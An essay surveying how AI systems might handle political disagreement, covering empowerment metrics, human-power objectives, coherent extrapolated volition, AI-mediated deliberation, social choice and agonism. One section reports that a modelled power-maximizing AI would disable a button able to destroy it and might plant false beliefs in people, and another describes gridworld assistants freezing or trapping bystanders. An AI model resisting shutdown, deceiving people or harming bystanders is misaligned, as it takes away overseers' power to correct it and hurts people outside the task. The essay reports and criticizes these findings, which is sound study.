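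Gustafsson argues that freedom of choice has no value for its own sake. The example is insurance that a person might buy, skip or get free. Reasonable people differ over whether to buy or skip, so a menu of both should offer more valuable freedom than being forced to buy. Adding free insurance to that menu can't make the freedom less valuable. But free insurance beats both other options, so a menu of all three offers no more valuable freedom than free insurance alone. It follows that being forced to take free insurance offers more valuable freedom than being forced to buy it, which can't be right because neither offers any freedom.

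The philosopher Thomas Hurka would reject the step that dismisses inferior options, because a person who turns down a worse option is still exercising agency. His reply fits politics fairly well. Voters who keep a good council they could have voted out have a kind of control that people with an equally good unelected council lack, as Pettit's comparison with newspaper editors suggests. But the value then lies in who decides, and the number of options is only a rough sign of it.

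Most people seem to side with Hurka. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare menus of hospitals for two identical patients. More than 80% judged a menu better overall at least once because it offered more freedom, even though its best hospital was no better than the other menu's. They did so in 48% of the cases where this was possible. But people may be less keen on choice when they have to choose themselves. Ferreira and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which participants valued a menu less than its best item, perhaps because they feared making a mistake.

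### Measuring how much people can influence

AI researchers needed a measure of openness that a machine could compute. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed one called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the motive with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it prepares them for more situations. The definition is

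empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action, S is what it observes afterwards, and I is mutual information, the number of bits of information the action gives about the result. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. If a vote decides between two school systems, the voters together have 1 bit of empowerment over the schools. They have about 0.53 bits if a corrupt official reverses one result in ten at random, and none if nobody counts the votes.

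Empowerment measures people's influence over outcomes, which entropy does not. In the country that tosses coins for its schools every year, entropy is at its maximum, but parents' empowerment over the schools is zero. So a designer who wanted to protect contestation would do better to measure people's influence than the variety of outcomes.

But influence over trivial things adds as much to empowerment as influence over important ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant that maximizes empowerment can prefer to give people broad control over things that serve none of their goals, rather than let them achieve every goal they might have. The choice among a thousand colours of paint is worth about 10 bits, ten times as much as the vote on schools. Measuring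 how clearly people's aims show up in the results doesn't solve the problem. If a voting machine swapped votes for common schools with votes for selective ones, the results would still reveal exactly what people had wanted, but they would get the opposite.

### Making human power the goal

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore measure power by the goals people could achieve. The AI doesn't guess what anyone actually wants. It considers many possible goals and estimates the probability C that a person would achieve each one if they tried, with a discount for delay. A person's power is

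I = log2 Σ C²

Squaring gives more weight to goals that a person can reliably achieve. If a parent's town has common schools and she could certainly get selective ones instead, she has log2(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power over the schools, ignoring the discount. If her chance of getting selective schools is only one half, she has log2(1 + 0.25) = 0.32 bits. Because every C is a probability, this method avoids comparing scores that different people measure on different scales.

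The AI then combines everyone's power in a way that favours the weakest:

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

The sum runs over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with little power. Heitzig and Potham prove that if ξ is 2, no gain to three others who started with one bit of choice each can make up for taking one person's last bit. With four such others, a large enough gain outweighs the loss. To protect a single dissenter against 10,000 neighbours in this way, the designer would have to set ξ above 13. In choosing ξ, the designer is therefore deciding how large a group must be before its gains can justify taking away one person's last bit of choice.

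In simple models, an AI with this objective offers no more options than people can handle and makes binding commitments so that people can plan. It also asks for confirmation before irreversible acts, since people sometimes give orders by mistake. In one case, where people err 10% of the time, it acts after an order and one confirmation.

Some of its other behaviour would worry anyone who wants people to be able to challenge it. It would usually let people pause it, but for most settings of the model it would disable a button that could destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would make their goals harder to achieve. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when measured total human power increases. They are clearly undesirable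 for contestation, because a public that can't abolish a system has lost an important way to challenge it, even if the system helps people reach many other goals.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) tries a more modest version with a coding assistant. The assistant learns to write only the stretch of code that a language model can easily predict, then stops and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. This resembles the division of labour that Burtch inferred from Kaggle, where programmers seemed to keep the choices they cared about. This method would transfer badly to politics, where a choice can be easy to predict but still important. A model might correctly guess how a lifelong party member will vote, but that wouldn't justify casting the vote for them.

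### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant usually works for a particular person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects other people nearby. In 400 randomly generated gridworlds, an assistant helped one simulated user while a bystander pursued their own goals. Some assistants maximized the user's empowerment, and others inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

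| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

No assistant aimed to harm anyone. One pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stood on it. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Assistants that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever the two came close. Assistants that maximized empowerment did this less, probably because they already expected the bystander to move around.

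Yang and colleagues count any loss, however small, so the 96% is stronger evidence than the rates near one half. The worlds were also tiny, at five squares by five. But the results suggest that a more capable assistant needn't do more damage, and they support the view that its objective matters more than its capability.

Yang and colleagues then had the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had been losing out, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved fewer goals. Nobody has a neutral way to decide how much each person's empowerment should count. If each side in the dispute over selective schools had its own assistant, each assistant could keep its side's options open by closing off the other side's options.

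### The long reflection

Some philosophers apply option value to the whole future. *Option value an introductory guide* notes that people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, have used it to argue for reducing existential risk. Extinction would remove every option, including the chance to change course later.

The same argument applies to lock-in. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, would debate what kind of future is worth having before doing anything irreversible. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill warns that advanced AI could let whoever controls it preserve their values indefinitely, and notes that past generations were confident about moral views that most people now find appalling. A society that had locked in its values in 1700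 would probably have locked in slavery. MacAskill doubts a complete long reflection will happen, but thinks societies could approach it by staying open to moral experiments.

One objection is that about 60 million people die every year, and technology postponed out of caution might have saved some of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future lives count as much as present ones, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. People dying now could reasonably reply that they gain nothing from the delay. Bostrom's calculation is also about survival, so it supports a long debate about values only if the debate makes the eventual choice much better.

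That depends on how people would use the openness. In the forest example, the government does whatever the research recommends. Suppose instead that it makes the right choice with probability r and otherwise makes the wrong one, clearing a valuable forest or keeping a worthless one. Waiting is then worth

77.5 × r + 27.5 × (1 − r)

This exceeds 60 only if r is above 65%. If powerful people use the extra time to gain control, or if debate divides people further, waiting may be worse than acting now on imperfect knowledge. So the case for keeping options open is weakest where people have most reason to fear the future, because the people who would later choose among those options are least likely to choose well.

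The reflection would also need some way to stop one country or company from locking in its values while the others were still debating. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that holding back change for so long would take a powerful world government, which might never give up its power. MacAskill recognizes the paradox that preventing a lock-in of values may require locking in some institutions first. An AI system that enforced the rules of the debate would be one such institution, and people would need a way to challenge its rulings without being able to end the debate for everyone.

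### Disagreement without doubt

These arguments give a reason to protect disagreement as a source of information. The ten towns should keep both kinds of school while their results might still show which is better, just as the government should keep the forest while research might show its value. Once the answer is known, the same calculation favors acting on it everywhere. If every town learned that common schools were better for all children, option value would give none of them a reason to keep a selective one.

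People may never run out of things to learn. New kinds of work change what schools are for, and each generation may discover values that its parents lacked. But an open question doesn't always justify waiting. In the forest example, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the chance of finding the answer within the year falls below about 22%. Many moral disputes have lasted for centuries, and few people would put the chance of settling one next year near that high.

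The calculation also depends on whose doubt is counted. An AI that had become confident that preservation was worth 40 would see no reason to wait, even if half the population was still unsure. In some disputes neither side has any doubt. Parents who are sure that selection harms children and parents who are sure that it helps them can both accept everything Arrow and Fisher wrote and still want to abolish the other's schools. They may be divided by a difference in values that no discovery will remove, which Przeworski thinks is common in politics. A case for letting both sides disagree permanently has to rest on something other than what they might still learn, such as fairness between them or the agonist claim that conflict is a lasting part of political life.

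## The view that disagreement should be resolved or fairly aggregated

Many people want disputes settled by evidence and argument where possible, and otherwise by a decision that treats each side fairly. If parents will never agree about selective schools, people with this view would prefer such a decision to an endless argument, even though letting the argument continue could also be a way of being fair. They see lasting disagreement as bad and would welcome an AI system that reduced it.

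Much disagreement comes from error or ignorance. Two parents may disagree about whether selection raises exam results, a question a good study could answer. Some convergence is also progress. Two hundred years ago many people defended slavery, and today hardly anyone does. That change would lower a measure of the variety of opinion, which is a good reason not to maximize such a measure.

Unresolved conflict also kills people. The United States ended its dispute over slavery through a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Force ended slavery there while many slaveholders remained unpersuaded, which makes the example awkward for people who believe in settling disputes by argument. Peaceful agreement is possible even on matters of life and death, but it can be slow. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how Americans rewrote the rules for allocating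 donated kidneys after complaints that the old rules might be unfair to the elderly. Doctors and patient groups praised the new rules, which take ten variables into account, but the process took 20 years.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal would have an AI work out what people would agree on if they were wiser. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. A superintelligent AI would extend this reasoning to everyone alive, predicting what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It would then act where those predicted wishes agree.

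Agreement here is a matter of degree. It counts for less if a person's predicted wishes contradict one another or could easily have come out differently, and for more if people hold them strongly. A strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%, unlike in a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity toward one particular future.

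LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky's later clarification that the AI should act only where people's wishes cohere and leave other matters alone. If humanity's course depends on decisions that people have not yet made, the AI should keep the options open and wait. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a fuller account of the proposal, gives the example of an AI that stops a paperclip maximizer from destroying people, because nearly everyone would want that, but lets them choose their own pizza toppings, because they would not agree on those. If nothing cohered at all, the designers would probably have defined volition badly and should think again.

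This seems to protect deep disagreements while resolving shallow ones. If parents would still be divided over selective schools after learning everything relevant, the AI would leave the question to the towns. If they would all come to favour common schools, the AI could introduce those schools now. But the parents objecting today could not tell which case they were in. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should stop once a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are too bad at predicting what others would come to want and too fond of meddling. The AI could sometimes go further, since a prediction that someone will later be horrified by their choice can outweigh the choice.

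The reason for this is moral progress. An American from 1800 who could see the year 2000 might be appalled by the end of slavery, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If such people could have vetoed the future, they would have blocked changes that their descendants value. Yet an AI that treats present objections as possible ignorance loses the most obvious test of whether it has predicted people correctly. Yudkowsky considered adding a "Last Judge", one person who would review the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the project, but this leaves very little room to contest a decision about everyone's future.

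The protection for divided questions also may not last. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky worries that a rule requiring compromise would be almost impossible to remove, and suggests allowing the whole system to be rewritten if agreement is strong enough. The rules about coherence might then remain only if humanity's predicted wishes supported them.

### Agreement that people reach themselves

In *Communicative Ethics*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1998) criticizes Immanuel Kant for supposing that each of us can test a moral rule alone by imagining ourselves in everyone else's position. Habermas thinks people's traditions and understanding of themselves differ too much for that, so they need to discuss the rule with one another. In his view, a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion, without coercion, after considering what following it would do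 to each person's interests and values. All relevant contributions must be heard, and only "the unforced force of the better argument" may decide the outcome.

Habermas distinguishes this kind of agreement, in which people convince one another that a rule deserves acceptance, from a bargain, which each party accepts for its own benefit. By this standard, an AI that simulated humanity's debate and carried out the result would probably repeat Kant's mistake. Yudkowsky's AI would at least predict how people would influence one another, but no real people would have been convinced.

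Habermas does not expect people in a society with many faiths and philosophies to agree on how to live, but he thinks they can still agree on rules that treat everyone fairly. Where people share no general interest even in such rules, he turns to compromise in his earlier work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*. For example, parents are unlikely to all agree on whether to keep or abolish selection, but they might all accept a rule that gives each town a vote and each child an appeal.

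The American philosopher John Rawls reached a similar division in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Rawls assumed that free people will always hold doctrines that are "incompatible yet reasonable", and looked for an overlapping consensus on basic political principles, which people with different doctrines support for their own reasons. A devout parent may defend freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist may defend it because the state should stay out of religion. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which each side would break once it became strong enough to win. People in an overlapping consensus would keep to the principles even then. Agonists such as Mouffe object that any consensus excludes someone, but Rawls's version at least leaves the doctrines themselves free to conflict.

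### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested whether AI can help people find agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, ran experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system, which they named the Habermas Machine, worked as follows:

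1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. A simulated election among these predicted rankings chose the drafts to show.
3. The members ranked the drafts for themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The machine wrote revised statements, and the members ranked those too.

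In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a member assigned to mediate, who earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and neither they nor the machine revised their statements after criticism. In other groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases, and a further test showed that the criticisms themselves had helped.

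People's opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share of a group from the majority's, so a group split 80% to 20% scored 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points over a session, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. In a comparison experiment, 372 people rated one another's opinions without mediation, and their agreement did not change. Groups also seemed to converge in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the method of mediation may matter more than whether the mediator is a machine.

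The smaller side made up 29% of a divided group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the machine's first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, the larger side grew more often, in 29% to 32% of rounds, compared with 20% to 26% for the smaller side. A statement can therefore give a minority more weight than its share of the group while opinion moves toward the majority.

Tessler and colleagues then held an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to resemble the UK population, who met for an hour a week for three weeks. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts.

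These are good results for an hour's work, but they fall short of Habermas's ideal. Members never spoke to one another, and the researchers had trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse. A statement that every child deserves a good school would please parents on both sides without settling their disagreement. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a disagreement that persists. They asked about opinions immediately before and after the sessions, so they could not tell whether the changes lasted. The machine also does not check facts, so a misinformed group could converge on a mistake.

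Later discussion has focused on what the machine might distort. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. If the second model misreads people who write in non-standard English, the simulated election will miscount their votes before they have seen any draft. The essay also notes that designers can choose the voting rule. An earlier version of the system tried rules ranging from weighting everyone equally to counting only the most dissatisfied member. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private mediation gives people little chance to form such relationships.

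### Three ways to reflect many views

When people don't agree, an AI system can still try to represent their disagreement fairly. Taylor Sorensen, a researcher on pluralistic alignment, distinguishes three ways to do this. The table applies them to a town where 60% of parents want common schools and 40% want selective ones.

| Form | What the model does | When someone asks which schools the town should run |
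|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Includes the whole range of reasonable answers in one response | It presents the case for each kind |
| Steerable pluralism | Adopts a particular perspective on request | It argues for selective schools if the user wants that side |
| Distributional pluralism | Matches the spread of answers in a population | It recommends common schools 60% of the time and selective ones 40% |

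The three forms can conflict. Sorensen (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment*, reports that post-training makes models better at covering several views in one answer but often worse at matching the distribution of answers in a population. For instance, when users ask for a random number, trained models almost always answer 7. One fix is to train a small specialist model on text from each of several communities and draw on all of them when answering, which improved all three forms.

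Each form requires a decision that the model cannot make neutrally. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives to offer and which population to match. Presenting many views is also not enough for contestation, because it doesn't give anyone the power to change a decision. A town that has to adopt one policy still needs a way to choose it.

### One decision for a hundred people

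Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Suppose 60 people prefer option A, which ends selection at eleven, and 40 prefer option B, which keeps it. Each person scores 1 if they get everything they want and 0 if they get nothing.

| Rule | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule: A always | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| Proportional random choice: A 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.4 | 52 |
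| Dividing the issue | 0.7 | 0.7 | 70 |

Majority rule satisfies the most people but gives the minority nothing, however often the question comes up. Random choice gives each side a chance of winning in proportion to its size, but lowers the expected total. Dividing the issue works best here because it has two parts that matter differently to the two sides. The 60 people care mostly about abolishing the entrance exam and the 40 about keeping advanced classes, each worth 0.7 to the side that wants it, so the town can abolish the exam and keep the classes. If the exam were worth 0.7 to both sides, the same deal would give the 60 people 0.7 each and the 40 people only 0.3 each, for a total of 54.

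With three options, each may lose to another in a majority vote, leaving no majority choice to follow. Suppose a third of parents rank common schools first, then mixed, then selective. Another third rank them mixed, selective, common, and the rest selective, common, mixed. Two thirds then prefer common to mixed, two thirds prefer mixed to selective, and two thirds prefer selective to common. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet four conditions at once. The conditions are that the method handles every possible set of individual rankings, respects unanimous preferences, ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and doesn't let one person's ranking always decide.

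Developers already aggregate preferences when they train a model on people's ratings, usually without choosing an aggregation rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the training formula as a hidden ballot box that can ignore what majorities want and that raters can manipulate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that a model trained on a sample of raters has to predict everyone else's preferences about answers that nobody has rated.

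### Judging a model by its effects on people

A language model has billions of settings, and nobody can vote sensibly on those. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose aggregating preferences over what the model does to people instead. For a single choice between A and B, a person's welfare in their framework is

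U = u × (p − ½)

Here u is how much the person gains if the model picks A instead of B, and p is the probability that it picks A. A model that tosses a coin scores zero for everyone. To cover many choices at once, Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the options by their features, such as a kidney patient's age, and assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. The model's impact is then a list of numbers showing how far its choices favour each feature on average. A person's welfare is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature.

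This makes a very complicated problem simple. The possible impacts form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible, and a designer can compute the settings that produce nearly all of them. A designer can therefore decide how benefits and harms should be distributed among people, then work backwards to the model.

The framework also shows what happens when a minority has more at stake. In this version of the example, each of the 60 gains 1 from A and each of the 40 loses 3.

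| Rule | Chance of A | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 100% | +0.5 | −1.5 | −30 |
| Proportional random choice | 60% | +0.1 | −0.3 | −6 |
| Highest total welfare | 0% | −0.5 | +1.5 | +30 |
| Nobody does worse than with a coin toss | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A great advantage of random choice is that nobody can gain by lying about what they want. In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that, if people may have any preferences over the outcomes, the only rules that both prevent such gains and respect unanimity are those that pick a person at random and follow their wishes. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that their narrower assumptions allow other rules that don't reward lying, including separate votes on each question the model will face. They also prove that designers can build a random choice among people into a single model, which has the same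 expected effect on everyone as the lottery.

Ordinary training on pooled ratings is close to such a lottery. If a model gives answers with the probabilities it learned from the ratings, and the mix of questions is the same in use as in training, its average effect is the same as if it answered each question as a randomly chosen rater would. Developers often optimize more strongly than this, and with a weak KL penalty even a slight majority among raters comes to dominate the model's answers, so the result is nearly majority rule.

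The last row of the table is an example of a harm floor, a limit on how badly the model may treat any individual. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that imposing floors is the same as maximizing total welfare with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below them. They tested floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers. Maximizing total welfare without floors, pooled training and random choice all left some people worse off than a coin toss would. Floors kept everyone above the chosen level, but average welfare fell as the floors rose, mostly because satisfying a few people's wishes made everyone else worse off.

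### Whether aggregation erases minorities

Defenders of aggregation can reply to critics that only crude methods deny influence to people with unusual preferences. Picking one person at random and following their preference gives a view held by 40 people in 100 a 40% chance, and negotiated deals and limits on how much anyone can be harmed can protect minorities even better. Arbital argues that under coherent extrapolated volition, vegans would not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals, because most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence and a small group that strongly opposed it should prevail.

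That reply depends on measuring how strongly people feel, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues' separate votes give people no reason to lie, because the votes count only which side each person is on. But a rule that ignores strength of feeling can badly hurt a minority with much at stake, as the first two rows of the table show. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random choice can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare in such cases, although they found nothing so extreme in four sets of real preferences. Separate votes can also fail if the majority decides each one and the same 60 out of 100 people are always on the same side, because the other 40 then lose every vote.

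Giving every group its share is dangerous if some people want terrible things. Suppose a good future is worth 1 to most people, but 1% of people would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. If a lottery made one person dictator, the expected value for the other 99% would be 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would be better off accepting a future worth 0 to them, so the 1% could demand almost everything in return for calling off the lottery. Thomas Cederborg raised this problem with a proposal for bargaining among people's extrapolated wishes, and in 2023 Yudkowsky agreed that it was reason enough not to start from such a lottery.

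A majority can also be dangerous. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers an AI that follows people's predicted wishes and always picks an option that would beat every other in a one-on-one vote. With only two options, such an AI would side with a 60–40 majority whatever that majority wanted to do to the minority. Arbital's page describes a hypothetical case in which 90% of humanity, even when fully informed, would happily own artificial people as slaves. Its remedy is to approve or reject the result according to the predicted wishes of those who contributed to building the AI. If the result were rejected, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that would lead to others being disregarded if given unchecked power. This might save the artificial people, but it gives a small group a veto over everyone else.

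Every method also needs a list of whose preferences count. A comment on Arbital's page notes that some people would give equal weight to everyone alive, others would include animals or the dead, and the rich might prefer weights based on present influence. Harm floors raise the same difficulty. In a slave society, a floor that covered slaveholders but not slaves would have protected slavery. Even a floor that covered everyone would have counted slaveholders' losses from abolition as harm to prevent, unless someone had first decided that they had no right to what they would lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that their method makes such choices explicit and open to challenge, but they leave open who should make them.

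## Agonism: the view that conflict is a permanent part of politics

Every method of combining people's preferences depends on earlier choices, such as whose preferences count and how much a minority may lose, and people disagree about those choices too. Agonists, named after *agon*, the Greek word for a contest, infer that political disagreement never rests on something everyone accepts, so a society should build good institutions for handling it and stop hoping to end it. Their argument applies even to parents who have no doubts about selective schools, unlike the argument for keeping options open.

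In *Agonistic Democracy*, Wenman (2013) identifies pluralism, tragedy and the value of conflict as the core of agonism. Pluralism here means that no neutral measure can rank people's values. For example, one parent wants schools to mix children of all abilities, and another wants the quickest learners to go as far as they can. Adding up utilities would require assigning weights to these aims, and agonists think any choice of weights already favours one side.

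Tragedy is the idea, taken from Greek drama, that in some conflicts every choice involves doing some wrong. In Sophocles' *Antigone*, a woman buries her brother, who died attacking the city, although its ruler has forbidden the burial. She has a duty to her family and he has one to the city, so whoever gives way fails in their duty. In the same way, a town might be right to abolish selection and still owe something to the children who would have flourished under it.

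The third idea is that conflict does some good. Friedrich Nietzsche admired the ancient Greeks for believing that talent develops through struggle, and for limiting the struggle. Athenians could vote to banish a citizen for ten years without accusing him of a crime. Nietzsche thought the original purpose of such votes was to protect the contest from anyone too dominant to have a rival.

A person can accept the first two ideas and reject the third. Thomas Hobbes, who lived through the English Civil War, also thought that people left to themselves would keep disagreeing about good and evil, but he concluded that they needed a ruler strong enough to decide for them. Agonists therefore have to explain why suppressing conflict is worse than living with it.

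### Turning enemies into adversaries

The best-known explanation, Mouffe's *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), starts from the work of Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi party in 1933. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), Schmitt argued that a dispute over religion, trade or anything else becomes political when it divides people into friends and enemies. Mouffe accepts much of this description but rejects Schmitt's conclusion that liberal democracy is doomed.

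In Mouffe's account, people form groups by contrast, so there is no "us" without a "them". Hostility can therefore arise in any social relation, and she calls this permanent possibility "the political". She uses "politics" to mean the practices and institutions that try to keep order in spite of it. Democracy can't abolish the division between us and them, but it can change how people treat the other side. She thinks the main task of democratic politics is to turn antagonism, in which people try to destroy an enemy, into agonism, in which they fight an adversary's ideas but accept the adversary's right to defend them.

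Adversaries share an allegiance to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require. Both groups of parents may believe in equal chances, for example, but one takes this to mean the same school for everyone and the other a place that any clever child can earn. Mouffe thinks argument cannot settle such a dispute. When people do change sides, she thinks it is more like a conversion than rational persuasion. She compares it to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientists adopt a new paradigm, or basic framework for their field. She regards compromises as pauses in a continuing confrontation.

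Mouffe then argues that every consensus excludes someone, because people can end a discussion only by making a decision that rules out other possibilities. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that procedures don't avoid this. People can follow a rule together only if they already share many judgements about how to apply it, so in her view no procedure is neutral between ways of life. Rawls and Habermas each try to keep part of politics free of clashes of value, and she agrees with each that the other fails.

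Suppose the ten towns agree that each will vote on its own schools. This defeats everyone who thinks that selection wrongs children wherever it happens and should be illegal nationwide, even though it looks neutral. It also gives no vote to the eleven-year-olds. The agreement may still be a good one, but on Mouffe's view, calling it the reasonable solution hides the fact that some people won and makes the agreement harder to challenge. She accepts that democracies have to exclude some demands, but thinks they should treat each exclusion as a political decision that somebody has to answer for.

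Mouffe also predicts that where the main parties offer no real choice, some people will lose interest and others will attach their passions to religious or ethnic identities that elections handle badly. She links the search for consensus to the rise of far-right parties in Europe. Her claim needs evidence about when conflicts ease and when they escalate, and her essay offers little. A sharper contest between parties might bring bored voters back, but it might also turn adversaries into enemies. *Understanding democratic conflicts* (2024) criticizes political theorists for rarely studying how democratic conflicts work, and uses sociology to do so.

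### Whether agonism assumes the agreement it denies

Several critics argue that agonists rely on a consensus they claim is impossible. The political theorist Eva Erman published one version of this argument in 2009, which Boomsma (2018) sets out in *The Pluralism of Agonistic Pluralism*. According to Mouffe, adversaries share a "symbolic space" that enemies lack. Erman replies that people need some shared idea of what is at stake even to oppose each other. Parents who fight over selection, for example, all know what selection is, and each side understands that the other is making a claim it could question. If enemies already share this much, Mouffe hasn't explained what changes when they become adversaries.

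Erman also argues that no one can know in advance that a conflict will never end, because people's aims and identities change as they argue. Erman adds in *Conflict and Universal Moral Theory* that values conflict within people as well as between them, which a picture of fixed, opposed camps leaves out.

Boomsma answers the first objection by separating understanding from political agreement. Two armies in a civil war may understand what they are fighting about but lack the commitment to equality and liberty that would let the loser live and compete again. This seems right, but it doesn't answer Erman's second objection. Even if conflict in general is permanent, any particular conflict may end. The dispute over whether slavery is acceptable has mostly ended, and no agonist needs to revive it. Mouffe herself allows that adversaries may stop disagreeing. An agonist therefore has reason to protect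 people's ability to start and continue disputes, but no reason to preserve the disputes that happen to exist.

Knops (2012), in *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation*, accuses Mouffe of a performative contradiction (saying something that conflicts with the act of saying it) because, he says, she offers everyone reasons to accept that no universal agreement based on reasons is possible. Gürsözlü, whom Knops cites, replies in Mouffe's defense that she presents agonism as one more political project trying to win support, so she can appeal to shared principles within that project without calling them universal. Knops answers that if some agreements are less partial than others, there could in principle be a least partial one, which would include everybody's interests.

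Neither of these arguments is decisive. Someone can argue that no argument convinces everyone and expect their own argument to fail with some people too. This is a contradiction only if making a claim commits the speaker to thinking that everyone could rationally accept it. That is Habermas's theory of language, which is part of what is in dispute. The argument about partial agreements also has a gap. Suppose three groups each make a demand, and any two of the demands can be met together but all three cannot. Even the least partial agreement will then satisfy two groups and exclude the third.

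Knops wants to keep most of agonism. He would treat "every consensus excludes someone" as a working assumption about real agreements, which people could disprove in a particular case. Deliberation would then have one stage for exposing differences and another for bridging them. In practice, both Knops and Mouffe would defend free questioning and room for unpopular views. They differ over an agreement that nobody currently opposes. Knops thinks it could be progress, while Mouffe sees it as a reason to look for whoever was excluded.

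Allyn Fives, another critic discussed by Knops, objects that if all standards belong to some context, agonists cannot say that one political system is better than another. Bobadilla (2025), in *Embracing Conflict*, applies Wenman's three ideas to the values behind scientific advice and defends a form of relativism that still leaves room for criticism. Agonists can criticize a dictatorship by appealing to their own commitment to equality, though they can't promise an argument that the dictator would have to accept.

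### What would restrain a real enemy

The political theorist Stephen White raises a more practical worry, that people who believe politics is at bottom a struggle between friends and enemies have no reason to obey the rules when breaking them would bring victory. Schmitt compared the limited wars between European states to duels between men of honour. White points out that the limits came from the duellists' code of honour and their equal status, since a duellist who put defeating his enemy first would fire just before the signal.

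Mouffe expects liberal democratic institutions to contain hostility, but White notes that the people who run those institutions may also think in terms of friends and enemies. His main example is the attempt by Donald Trump and some of his supporters to overturn the 2020 US presidential election. Courts and state election officials resisted, and White thinks they did so because they refused to see politics in terms of friends and enemies.

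*Agonistic democracy and populism*, a later essay by Mouffe in the magazine Electra, suggests a reply. She keeps the word "enemy" for those who reject the shared principles of the contest, so agonists needn't treat a movement that wants to end elections as a legitimate adversary. This gives democrats a criterion for exclusion, but in a bitter election each side can accuse the other of rejecting those principles, and by Mouffe's account no neutral judge can decide between them.

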